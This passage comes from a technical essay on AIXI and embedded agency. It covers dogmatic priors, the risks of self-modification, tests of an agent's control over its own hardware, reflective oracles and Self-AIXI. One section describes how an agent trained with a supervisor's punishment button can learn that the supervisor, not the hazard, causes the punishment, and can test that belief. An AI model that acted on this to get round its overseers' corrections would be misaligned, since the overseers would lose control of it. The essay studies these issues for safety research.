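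The agent uses Bayes' rule correctly. If 1,000 such agents started in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about 122 of the first group and all of the second would be left after 20 steps, so a survivor should give the risky environment a probability of 11%. But all 122 survivors in the risky environment underestimate the danger by a factor of nine. An AIXI that had been lucky with memory errors could similarly conclude that they were harmless.

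Surviving gives AIXI no evidence about whether an action it has never taken is fatal. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either do something safe or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so the hypotheses that the jump is fatal and that it is harmless keep their prior odds. AIXI can become certain that it won't die while still believing that it could die by jumping. The same is true of $m$ until AIXI first takes it. Wyeth wrote in a comment on Bensinger's post that the probability of an ending eventually approaches zero, but that an ending could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

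### How the choice of machine can make AIXI avoid an action forever

The subtraction example showed that the shortest continuation can depend on the programming language, which for AIXI is set by the universal machine that defines the prior. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that one response to this problem, for pure prediction, is that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. When the data follow a deterministic program, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter show that there can be no comparable guarantee for AIXI's performance.

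They prove this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Let $\nu$ be an environment that gives the same percepts as the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first action that departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". They then form a new mixture,

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

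where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment in AIXI's class still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts assign the same probability to every percept, and their shares stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

Now scale all values so that the highest possible value is 1. If the agent takes any action $b$ other than the one $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most its share:

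$$V^*_{\xi'}(hb)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot1\;<\;\varepsilon$$

When the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ matches $\xi$, so $\pi$ has the same value under both. AIXI follows $\pi$ if this value is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% certain that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell, and it sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

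Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI, which is worse than random guessing. The threat does not work on an agent that looks only one step ahead, because such an agent ignores the rewards it would lose later. They also note, however, that in ergodic Markov decision processes, which have no traps, a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing does learn to act optimally.

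A narrower threat is enough to prevent self-modification. Suppose $\nu$ imitates $\xi$ until the agent takes $m$ and leads to hell only then. By the same calculation, $m$ is worth less than $\varepsilon$, so AIXI never takes it as long as some other course of action is worth more than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it plans with the predictions of $\xi$. As with the red button, no percept can weaken the threat, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions until the agent takes $m$.

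The same kind of threat can also make AIXI modify itself. If $\nu$ leads to hell unless the agent takes $m$ at the step when the warehouse lock opens, AIXI overwrites its planner at that step, provided that $\xi$ gives $m$ a value above $\varepsilon$. Until the lock opens, the two priors give every percept the same probability. Bensinger worried that AIXI's prior would give too little weight to death. A universal prior can also give it far too much, which would protect AIXI from dropping anvils on itself but stop it from making harmless repairs.

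These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define in a way that excludes them. One proposal requires that a machine be able to run another machine's programs with only a few extra bits. The dogmatic machine needs about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits to run a program written for the original, or about 7 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. To run the dogmatic machine's programs on the original, the extra length includes a description of $\pi$. The proposal also requires someone to choose the machine used for comparison. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this choice by ranking universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

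Other priors cause different failures. For an agent that cares only about its first $n$ steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that combines the agent's actions with $n$ random bits before passing them to the environment. All action sequences are then equally good, so AIXI's tie-breaking rule would determine whether it overwrites its planner. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any actions.

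Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's lack of exploration to its discounting of future rewards, which forces it to start collecting rewards early, while it still relies heavily on its prior. Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Under the dogmatic prior against $m$, about one draw in a hundred would select a hypothesis without the threat, and the agent would then take $m$ if it were the best action under that hypothesis. The experiment would be useful only if the planner survived to see the result. BayesExp, an exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss, must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

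## What an agent could learn before it changes itself

The self-modifying action $m$ may replace the planner, so AIXI's evidence about $m$ has to come from events that the planner survives. Most proposals for getting this evidence come from Bensinger's dialogue and the comments under it. They differ in which of the three warehouse hypotheses they can tell apart. Taking $m$ leads to a reward of 90 under "I stay in control", 70 under "a successor works" and 0 under "the machine fails". Leaving the code alone earns 50.

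### Sensors pointed at the machine

Xia's scanner, which reports the state of every transistor, can help AIXI distinguish between hypotheses about the hardware. If AIXI didn't know whether $m$ writes over the planner or over a spare file, a record of which memory cells are active during planning could settle the question. But under all three warehouse hypotheses, $m$ writes over the planner. All three also predict the same scanner readings while the planner runs normally, so these readings don't change their relative odds.

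Hutter expects an agent to learn much of this from an ordinary camera. Wyeth reported in a comment under Bensinger's post that he had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, who thought it would not matter in practice. People who write on paper can see their own hand holding the pen, and an agent with a camera would likewise watch its actions take effect and form a model of its hardware. Wyeth's summary makes a possible exception for the part that produces and stores the actions, which is the part that $m$ overwrites. AIXI could therefore learn from a camera to look after its arm and its battery, but it might not learn about that part.

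### Changes that the engineers can undo

Xia also suggests putting AIXI through many hardware changes that are barely safe. For example, the engineers might stick a magnet to one fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. Bensinger objects that a change to AIXI's memory may also erase its memory of the change. A log kept outside the machine would help. He also objects that this training covers only the hazards its designers thought of.

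The commenter dankane described a test AIXI could run if it suspected that its actions reach the world only through the computer BRAIN. It could alter BRAIN slightly, so that BRAIN's output differs from AIXI's choice at a moment when little depends on it. Bensinger replied that AIXI still wouldn't expect any change to BRAIN that was completely unprecedented in its experience. But the test is meant to create a precedent.

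In the warehouse, the engineers could connect the robot's arm to a second processor for one second. This processor always orders the arm to the left, while the planner keeps running and orders it to the right. Then they restore the original connection. Suppose the arm goes left. "I stay in control" gave this result a probability of only 0.1, because under that hypothesis the arm normally obeys AIXI whatever other code is connected to it. The other two hypotheses gave it 0.9. For the agent that started with odds of 8 : 1 : 2, the new odds are

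$$8\times0.1\;:\;1\times0.9\;:\;2\times0.9\;=\;0.8:0.9:1.8$$

and the value of $m$ falls from 71.8 to

$$\frac{0.8\times90+0.9\times70+1.8\times0}{3.5}\approx38.6$$

This is below 50, so after one second of relevant data the agent reverses its decision and keeps its code. A million steps of sorting parcels could not affect that decision.

The odds between a working and a failed successor are still 1 : 2, because both hypotheses predicted the result equally well. The test provides evidence about whether other code can take over the arm, but none about whether the new sorting program is any good. To learn that, AIXI could watch another robot run the program. If success has a probability of 0.9 under the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under "the machine fails", seeing the program succeed changes the odds to 8 : 9 : 2. The value of $m$ is then 71.1, almost the same as before either observation,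 and AIXI takes $m$ after all. But the probability of "a successor works" has risen from 9% to 47%, so the estimate now depends much more on that hypothesis.

AIXI has a reason to run the arm test itself. Before the test, it assigns a 32% chance to the arm going left, in which case it would keep its code and earn 50. If the arm goes right, $m$ will be worth 87.3. Its expected reward with the test is therefore 75.5, and it would give up as many as 3.6 points to run it. The cautious agent, with odds of 2 : 1 : 8, would give up as many as 3.1.

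Both figures are based on the assumption that AIXI believes the engineers can restore the connection. Under another hypothesis, connecting the second processor wrecks the robot. As with the red button, AIXI has observed nothing that counts against this hypothesis. If the engineers run the test themselves, AIXI learns the result regardless of what it believed about the risk.

The test also has to resemble $m$ closely enough. Suppose that only 5 of the 8 units of weight on "I stay in control" belong to the general rule that the arm always obeys AIXI. The other 3 belong to the rule that the arm obeys AIXI except in short tests like this one, which predicts the result as well as the other hypotheses do. The value of $m$ then changes as follows:

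| Tests in which the arm goes left | All 8 on the general rule | 5 on the general rule, 3 on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 1 | 38.6 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 57.0 |
| Very many | 23.3 | 56.7 |

In the right-hand column, AIXI takes $m$ no matter how often the engineers repeat the test. They could make the exception less plausible by making the test more like $m$. For example, they might load the whole new program for a minute, record what the robot does, restore the planner from a backup and show it the recording. But every such test involves restoring the planner, which nobody does after $m$.

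### Damage to other machines

In the thought experiment with several copies of AIXItl in one room, matheist expected the survivors to learn about anvils from seeing a twin crushed. Another commenter, cromulented, answered that AIXI can't learn about death this way, because the twin's destruction only gives AIXI a new percept and doesn't end its own stream of percepts.

AIXI can learn what would stop its percepts before they stop, but it needs a hypothesis that predicts the percepts of both machines with one rule. If a program with a separate rule for each machine is 20 bits longer than a program with one shared rule, it gets about a millionth of the weight, so AIXI will mostly expect an anvil to do to its own camera what it did to the twin's. As with the other warehouse robots, watching the twin doesn't change the odds between "I stay in control" and "a successor works".

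The commenter itaibn0 proposed a different arrangement, in which one AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places. The machines share their data, so the agent receives a single percept that combines all their sensors, with a blank for any that no longer work. The agent can learn that it can no longer see or act in a place once the machine there is destroyed. The question is whether it would then be irrational about losing all of the machines.

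Another commenter, lmm, asked why the agent would care. It might learn that destroying a certain building in New York makes New York look black, and still regard the building as only a useful ally. itaibn0 replied that even an agent that knew it was physical shouldn't mind losing machines if the loss didn't make its goals harder to reach. If the loss does reduce the agent's reward, AIXI's equation already gives the agent a reason to prevent it. The agent also wouldn't treat its machines quite like allies, because their actions match its own output.

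These machines carry out AIXI's own actions, so they can provide evidence about control that a twin cannot. Suppose AIXI runs ten warehouse robots and uses $m$ on only one. That robot's arm may keep obeying AIXI, sort parcels by itself or stop, and each outcome favours a different hypothesis. If the arm sorts by itself, an outcome with probability 0.9 under "a successor works" and 0.1 under each of the other hypotheses, the odds change from 8 : 1 : 2 to 8 : 9 : 2, the same odds that the arm test and the other robot's success produced together.

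The planner survives this trial because it is still running on nine other machines. No such trial shows what happens when the last machine is lost, so a hypothesis that makes an exception for that machine keeps its prior odds. As itaibn0 acknowledged, cutting the communication lines would split the agent into several, and it isn't clear how these could learn to behave sensibly.

### Rewards and punishments from a supervisor

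Xia also suggests, following Hutter, that a person watch AIXI and press a reward or punishment button. As AIXI lifts the anvil, its reward falls a little, and it learns to put the anvil down. Xia argues that an agent so good at prediction would generalise from eight painful dangers to a ninth.

This training separates hypotheses about the supervisor. In the warehouse, AIXI keeps its code if it expects a penalty of 22 points for issuing $m$, because 71.8 minus 22 is just below 50. But the odds about what $m$ does to the machine are still 8 : 1 : 2. Bensinger draws out several consequences:

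- AIXI learns what its programmers consider deadly. If it expects them to overlook an unusual threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid it.
- Small punishments near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and AIXI might jump to find out. To prevent this, the expected punishment may have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI does.
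- AIXI can see the supervisor's hands move towards the button before each punishment. It will suspect that there would be no punishment without the hands, and when it gets a chance to check, it will find that it was right.

Using punishments to teach AIXI to avoid cliffs becomes less reliable as AIXI gets better at learning. The training is meant to make AIXI believe that cliffs cause the punishments, but supervisors cause them, and a good learner will eventually work that out. Rewards for self-improvement have a similar weakness, because they teach AIXI which upgrades people like rather than what an upgrade would do.

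Xia proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger answers that if AIXI ever tests this belief, it will discover that the belief is false. If the expected punishment is severe enough to prevent a test, AIXI may also come to expect it from other actions and become unpredictable.

### Learning the value of an upgrade

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted an agent that could predict the benefit of more computing resources. As he explains in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), an agent with limited resources can only approximate its own equations. It can't use those resources to work out what it would calculate with more, and the environment keeps changing while it tries.

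His "self-modelling agent" therefore doesn't look ahead through its own future decisions. It looks back over its history, calculates how much utility followed each past action, and treats these figures as further observations to learn from. Let $u(h_j)$ be the utility at step $j$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. At time $t$, the observed value of step $i$ is

$$ov_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

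rounded to one of a finite set of numbers. The denominator scales up the finite sum so that it is comparable with an infinite one. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent upgrades its processor at step 4 of 6:

| Step | Action | Utility | Observed value at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | Sort | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | Sort | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | Upgrade | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Sort | 0.6 | 6.0 |
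| 6 | Sort | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The agent then looks for the most probable program that accounts for its observations and these values together, with shorter programs favoured. That program predicts the value $r$ that the next action $a$ would get, and the agent picks the action with the highest

$$v(h_ta)=\sum_r\rho\big(ov_t(t+1)=r\mid h'_ta\big)\,r$$

where $h'_t$ is the history with the observed values added. This formula has no max over later actions, so it doesn't assume that the same planner will choose them. If different code earned the utility after an earlier change, the observed values include what that code earned.

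The agent needs examples of upgrades, a record of the utility before and after each one, and a way for that record to survive the change. One upgrade provides little evidence. In the table, the sorting at step 3 gets a value of 4.8 mainly because an upgrade happened to follow it, and the agent needs more cases to tell the effect of sorting from the effect of the upgrade. In an email exchange with Hibbard (2015), Fallenstein described an agent whose average score rises significantly each time it buys better hardware. Even a model far too small to simulate the real world could learn this pattern and predict a higher score after the next purchase.

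An agent can get some of the examples by observing other agents. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, expects the preference for short programs to favour a single explanation of both the agent's own improvements and those it sees in others. He also cites a study of chess programs that found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. People can use such a relation to predict how well an improved program will play before they build it.

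Hibbard also planned a training stage in which people force upgrades and damage from the environment on the agent, so that it can learn how each affects its values. The agent may choose such changes for itself only after this stage. This is Xia's idea of barely safe changes with upgrades included, and it has the same limit, which is that the agent can learn only from changes that leave it with a record and some way to use that record.

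For a change unlike any in the record, the agent depends on its prior, as AIXI does, but it uses a single program where AIXI averages over many. If its candidates were the three warehouse hypotheses, with odds of 8:1:2, it would value $m$ at 90 and ignore the 18% chance of failure. Hibbard admits a related uncertainty about agents that might alter people to get higher ratings from them. Whether penalties for past cases prevent future ones depends on how accurately the model generalises.

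### Traps and the cost of exploring

An agent could try to collect the missing data by exploring, but exploring may lead it into a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that no algorithm can guarantee that an agent will never enter a trap in an arbitrary environment, and Hutter's "heaven and hell" example illustrates this.

This part of the difficulty isn't special to AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is still optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. In the warehouse, an agent with odds of 8 : 1 : 2 is therefore right, given those odds, to take $m$, even if the machine then fails.

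A more demanding standard asks the agent to learn to act optimally in every computable environment. An agent with policy $\pi$ is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

with probability one. The standard asks only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it then is, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing satisfies it. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that meets this standard will eventually either suffer destruction or lose the ability to bring it about.

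Their theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to approach the maximum possible reward forever. The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent is in a certain kind of situation infinitely often, but tries some computable plan there only $n$ times.
2. Construct an environment that matches the true one until the plan has run $n+1$ times and gives maximal reward forever after that. It is computable, and it fits everything the agent ever sees.
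3. In this environment, the agent is repeatedly one attempt away from heaven and never makes the attempt. Its value stays below the best possible value by more than some fixed margin, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

This reverses a dogmatic prior, with heaven in place of hell. The agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often, including any plan with at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying it. The probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the probability is less than 1% after 500 attempts. The agent survives only if it becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", since an advanced agent that can't destroy itself has usually lost much of its power to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal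 only on average over time, such as those that use Thompson sampling.

The theorem holds for any definition of destruction. Cohen and colleagues mention one in which the agent's future percepts no longer depend on its actions. This also happens when a successor takes over, even one that works well. If $m$ stays available and always has some minimum chance of handing over control, an agent that explores so thoroughly will eventually hand over control.

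AIXI explores less than this. Orseau showed that it isn't asymptotically optimal, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes. Cohen and colleagues use an agent with two actions to illustrate how it can stop exploring. Action 0 always earns 1/2. Action 1 earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, trying action 1 at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that action 1 will never earn anything. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never makes one. If action 1 starts earning 1 at step 150, the agent misses half the available reward from then on.

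This agent neglects action 1 even though its prior isn't dogmatic and the action isn't dangerous. AIXI could also neglect a harmless test of its own hardware if it expected to gain too little from the test. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable, though, to stop exploring when actions can be fatal. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

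### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Human children explore while their parents protect them from the worst dangers. Cyan remarked under Bensinger's post that his children would have made the equivalent of the anvil mistake long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. V_V thought AIXI might need built-in instincts for self-preservation, or a guardian to protect it until it had learned enough.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that follows this idea. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs, as AIXI does. It never explores on its own, but hands control to a mentor for some steps. The probability that it does so rises with how much it expects the mentor's actions and their results to change its beliefs about the environment and the mentor.

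If Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded, two results can be proved: the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Mentee's prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so it can't keep expecting to learn a substantial amount forever. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately. If it were earning less reward than that policy would, it would notice and change its behaviour.

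Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three agents that kept exploring on their own until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. This is a favourable case, because the mentor knew every danger in advance.

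Cohen and colleagues don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. It explores as safely as its mentor, but it may generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs. This risk applies to code changes because Mentee gets no direct evidence about $m$ if the mentor never uses it. With the warehouse odds of 8 : 1 : 2, Mentee would take $m$ the first time it was in control and the lock was open.

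A stricter rule would prevent this. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier agent, for environments with finitely many states, that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen its mentor do so. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, for an agent that can ask an advisor to act for it. The proof assumes that the environment is one of finitely many finite environments. An agent that follows the stricter rule won't overwrite its planner on a guess. But it also won't make a useful change unless its mentor has already made that change in the same state, which can't happen if states never repeat exactly.

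### Ignorance or a bad prior

The commenter Peterdjones thought that imperfect training might be good enough. People still take some foolish risks despite pain, but pain prevents most suicidal mistakes, and an AIXI that destroyed itself would only waste money. Bensinger replied that the reason for a mistake matters as well as how often it happens. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, while AIXI might do so because it started with wrong assumptions about what it is.

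In Bensinger's view, AIXI's mistakes are excusable only when they come from insufficient data, because AIXI is supposed to make only that kind of mistake. An agent called AIMU, which knows the true environment from the start, never makes such mistakes, but nobody can build one. A bad prior is a design fault, and Bensinger hoped that a better design could remove it completely.

The warehouse example suggests that we can tell ignorance from an error of the prior by asking which errors would disappear if AIXI had all the data it could safely collect. If the whole weight of 8 belongs to the general rule that the arm always obeys AIXI, a few tests almost eliminate the mistaken belief, so the original error was mostly ignorance. If 3 of the 8 belong to a rule that makes an exception for short tests, no number of short tests removes that part of the belief, so it is an error of the prior.

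Bensinger claimed that AIXI can never form an accurate model of how changes will affect its mind, even with unlimited representative data. That looks too strong if the data include survivable changes to AIXI's own machine. Suppose again that "I stay in control" starts with a billion times the weight of a handover hypothesis. Each successful arm test multiplies the odds in favor of the handover by 9, so ten multiply them by about 3.5 billion, making the handover more likely. Elsewhere Bensinger was more cautious and told Cyan that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually arrived at an idea of death.

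But ten tests can't show how far the handover rule extends. "AIXI loses control whenever other code drives the arm" and "AIXI loses control during the engineers' tests" both predict all ten results, but only the first implies anything about $m$. If the second rule is 10 bits shorter on AIXI's universal machine, AIXI will favour it by about a thousand to one when the lock opens.

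## Variants of AIXI that model their own actions, 2015 to 2026

In the arm test, AIXI's record contained both the order its planner gave and the movement of the arm, so AIXI could see that the two differed. If the engineers had altered the order inside the planner, AIXI would have recorded the altered order as its own choice and noticed nothing wrong. Its hypotheses take its actions as given and don't assign probabilities to them. Since 2015, researchers have designed variants of AIXI that predict their own actions, or work out afterwards which actions they would have chosen.

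### Induction for an agent inside its world

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what problem a learning agent faces when its environment computes it. He started from Solomonoff's problem, which has three parts: a set of environments, a way to score predictions and a weight for each environment. The total score of a prediction algorithm $A$ is

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\ell(M)}\sum_t\log A_t(M)$$

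where $A_t(M)$ is the probability that $A$ gave to the bit that program $M$ printed at turn $t$. Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal solution to this problem.

Soares called the version for agents inside their world "naturalized induction" and considered all three parts unsolved. Perhaps the environments should be the ones that contain $A$, but nobody had satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The environments should also include the real world, whose laws may differ from those physicists now accept. The weights should favour simple worlds, but it isn't obvious how to measure the simplicity of a "possible reality".

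Scoring is the part most relevant to self-modification. The environment can now act on $A$'s internals, and $A$ might build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. Soares didn't know how a score should account for any of this. If a self-modifying action $m$ replaces $A$ at turn 100, Solomonoff's formula still requires $A$'s prediction for turn 101, which doesn't exist. Using the successor's prediction would score a different algorithm.

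Solomonoff's predictor also relies on being larger than every environment it considers. Limiting its size doesn't help because a limited predictor, like AIXItl, needs more steps per turn than it allows its hypotheses. Any world that contains the predictor needs at least as many steps as the predictor does, so no such world is among its hypotheses, and it gives zero probability to its own existence. Soares concluded that an agent inside its world must reason about environments it can't compute, and that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later surveyed the wider group of problems, including those of an agent made of parts it can modify.

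### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how agents with unlimited computing power could avoid the size problem. They used a special kind of oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. An oracle normally answers questions only about ordinary programs. Questions about programs that consult the oracle need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

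Given a program $T$ and a number $q$, the oracle answers whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $q$. If the probability is exactly $q$, it may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.7, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite yes would make the probability 0 and a definite no would make it 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes 30% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

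An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions $a$ and $b$ whose values lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1+V(a)-V(b))$ and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the answer is yes, the agent takes $a$, and otherwise it takes $b$. When the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but this does no harm because the actions are equally good. Such ties were one of the two reasons why no program could converge on AIXI's choices.

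Researchers at MIRI used this method to build reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses can include exact copies of it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to an old problem in game theory. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what the other players do. This is hard to arrange when everyone plays a best response. If I add your best strategy to the strategies I consider, my own best strategy may change to one that you don't consider.

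Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of limit computable strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such priors come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In unknown games, players who use Thompson sampling also come arbitrarily close to one.

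Reflective oracles remove the limit on what AIXI can represent. If an error corrupts the agent's record and the planner keeps running, ordinary AIXI has only an approximate hypothesis about what happens next, while reflective AIXI has an exact one, which runs reflective AIXI on the corrupted record. Reflective AIXI can also represent another reflective agent taking over the machine.

But reflective AIXI's oracle adds no data. Hypotheses that differ only about $m$ keep their prior odds whether or not they use an oracle, so with odds of 8 : 1 : 2 the warehouse robot still values $m$ at 71.8. Reflective AIXI also still maximizes over its later actions.

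Wyeth and Hutter nonetheless call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because it is limit computable. The one serious limitation they see is that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. A faster processor can't improve decisions that are already exact, so the model can't explain why a real machine would upgrade its processor.

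### Self-AIXI and the problem of trusting oneself

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced an agent whose value formula, unlike AIXI's, uses a prediction of how the agent will choose its later actions. Self-AIXI keeps a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following, and updates it by Bayes' rule on its own actions. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\big[\,r+\gamma V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(hae)\,\big]$$

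The bracket contains $V^\zeta$, the value of behaving as Self-AIXI predicts it will, where AIXI would have $V^*$, the value of choosing optimally from then on. If $\zeta$ predicts the coin flip from the earlier example, Self-AIXI correctly values the last step at 1/2.

Self-AIXI was designed to replace planning with learning, not to handle code changes. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search for good moves and then train themselves to predict what the search will find. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of this. It may begin by expecting to act at random, but each time it picks the best next action, $\zeta$, its model of its own actions, has one more good choice to learn from. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

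They also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. They didn't construct a policy class that includes it, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles.

The second assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the value that the agent loses, compared with perfect play, after the history $h$. The assumption limits how much larger this loss can be after an action the agent wouldn't take:

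$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\tfrac1\gamma$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the proof requires the expected loss after the worst action to be at most about 11% larger than the expected loss after the agent's own action. It needs this limit because Self-AIXI only checks that no single change of action would help. If a single change can gain at most 0.001 and $\alpha=0.05$, the total loss is below $0.001/(1-0.9\times1.05)$, or about 0.018.

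Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in unusual classes of environments. Wyeth objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent on one island would like to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 0.6, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI values jumping in at 1, because it will choose to swim. If $\zeta$ assigns swimming only a 50% chance, Self-AIXI values jumping in at 0.5 and stays. It never jumps, so it gets no evidence to update $\zeta$ about what it would do in the water.

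Self-AIXI's caution is a mistake in this example, because the same planner would still be choosing after the jump. The same caution may be justified after a self-modifying action, but the record doesn't distinguish the two cases. Two policies in $\zeta$ that agree on every history without $m$ keep their prior odds until the agent takes $m$, even if one behaves as usual after $m$ and the other follows the new sorting program. The same is true of two environments that agree on every history without $m$. Self-AIXI can represent a change of controller directly, as a change in its own policy, but it still has no evidence about whether $m$ causes one. The untested prediction is now in the mixture over policies instead of the mixture over environments, where AIXI had it.

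### Two ways to continue after an action AIXI didn't choose

AIXI's definition leaves open more than what AIXI does after $m$. The definition picks the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines what AIXI does after any history it can produce, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. Such a history can arise if something interferes with the planner.

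Wyeth illustrates the danger with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. Suppose a task in a room without radiation earns a reward of 0.6. In an irradiated room, the right action earns 1 and the wrong action earns 0, but radiation reverses half of the robot's choices. The robot therefore earns an average of 0.5 per task in the irradiated room and should avoid it.

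The usual way to extend AIXI is to leave the recorded actions as they are and choose the best action from there. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly, and who doesn't take the friend's mistakes as a sign that the game is unusual. In AIXI's record of the irradiated room, the right action always earned 1 and the wrong action 0. AIXI intends to take the right action next time, so it values the room at 1 and keeps going back.

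Wyeth and Hutter's alternative ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what AIXI would have done. Fix a rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI's policy $\pi$ gives one definite action for each history. Then, from the percepts alone, define

$$a^*_t=\pi\big(a^*_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{off}}(a_{<t}\,e_{<t})=\pi\big(a^*_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big)$$

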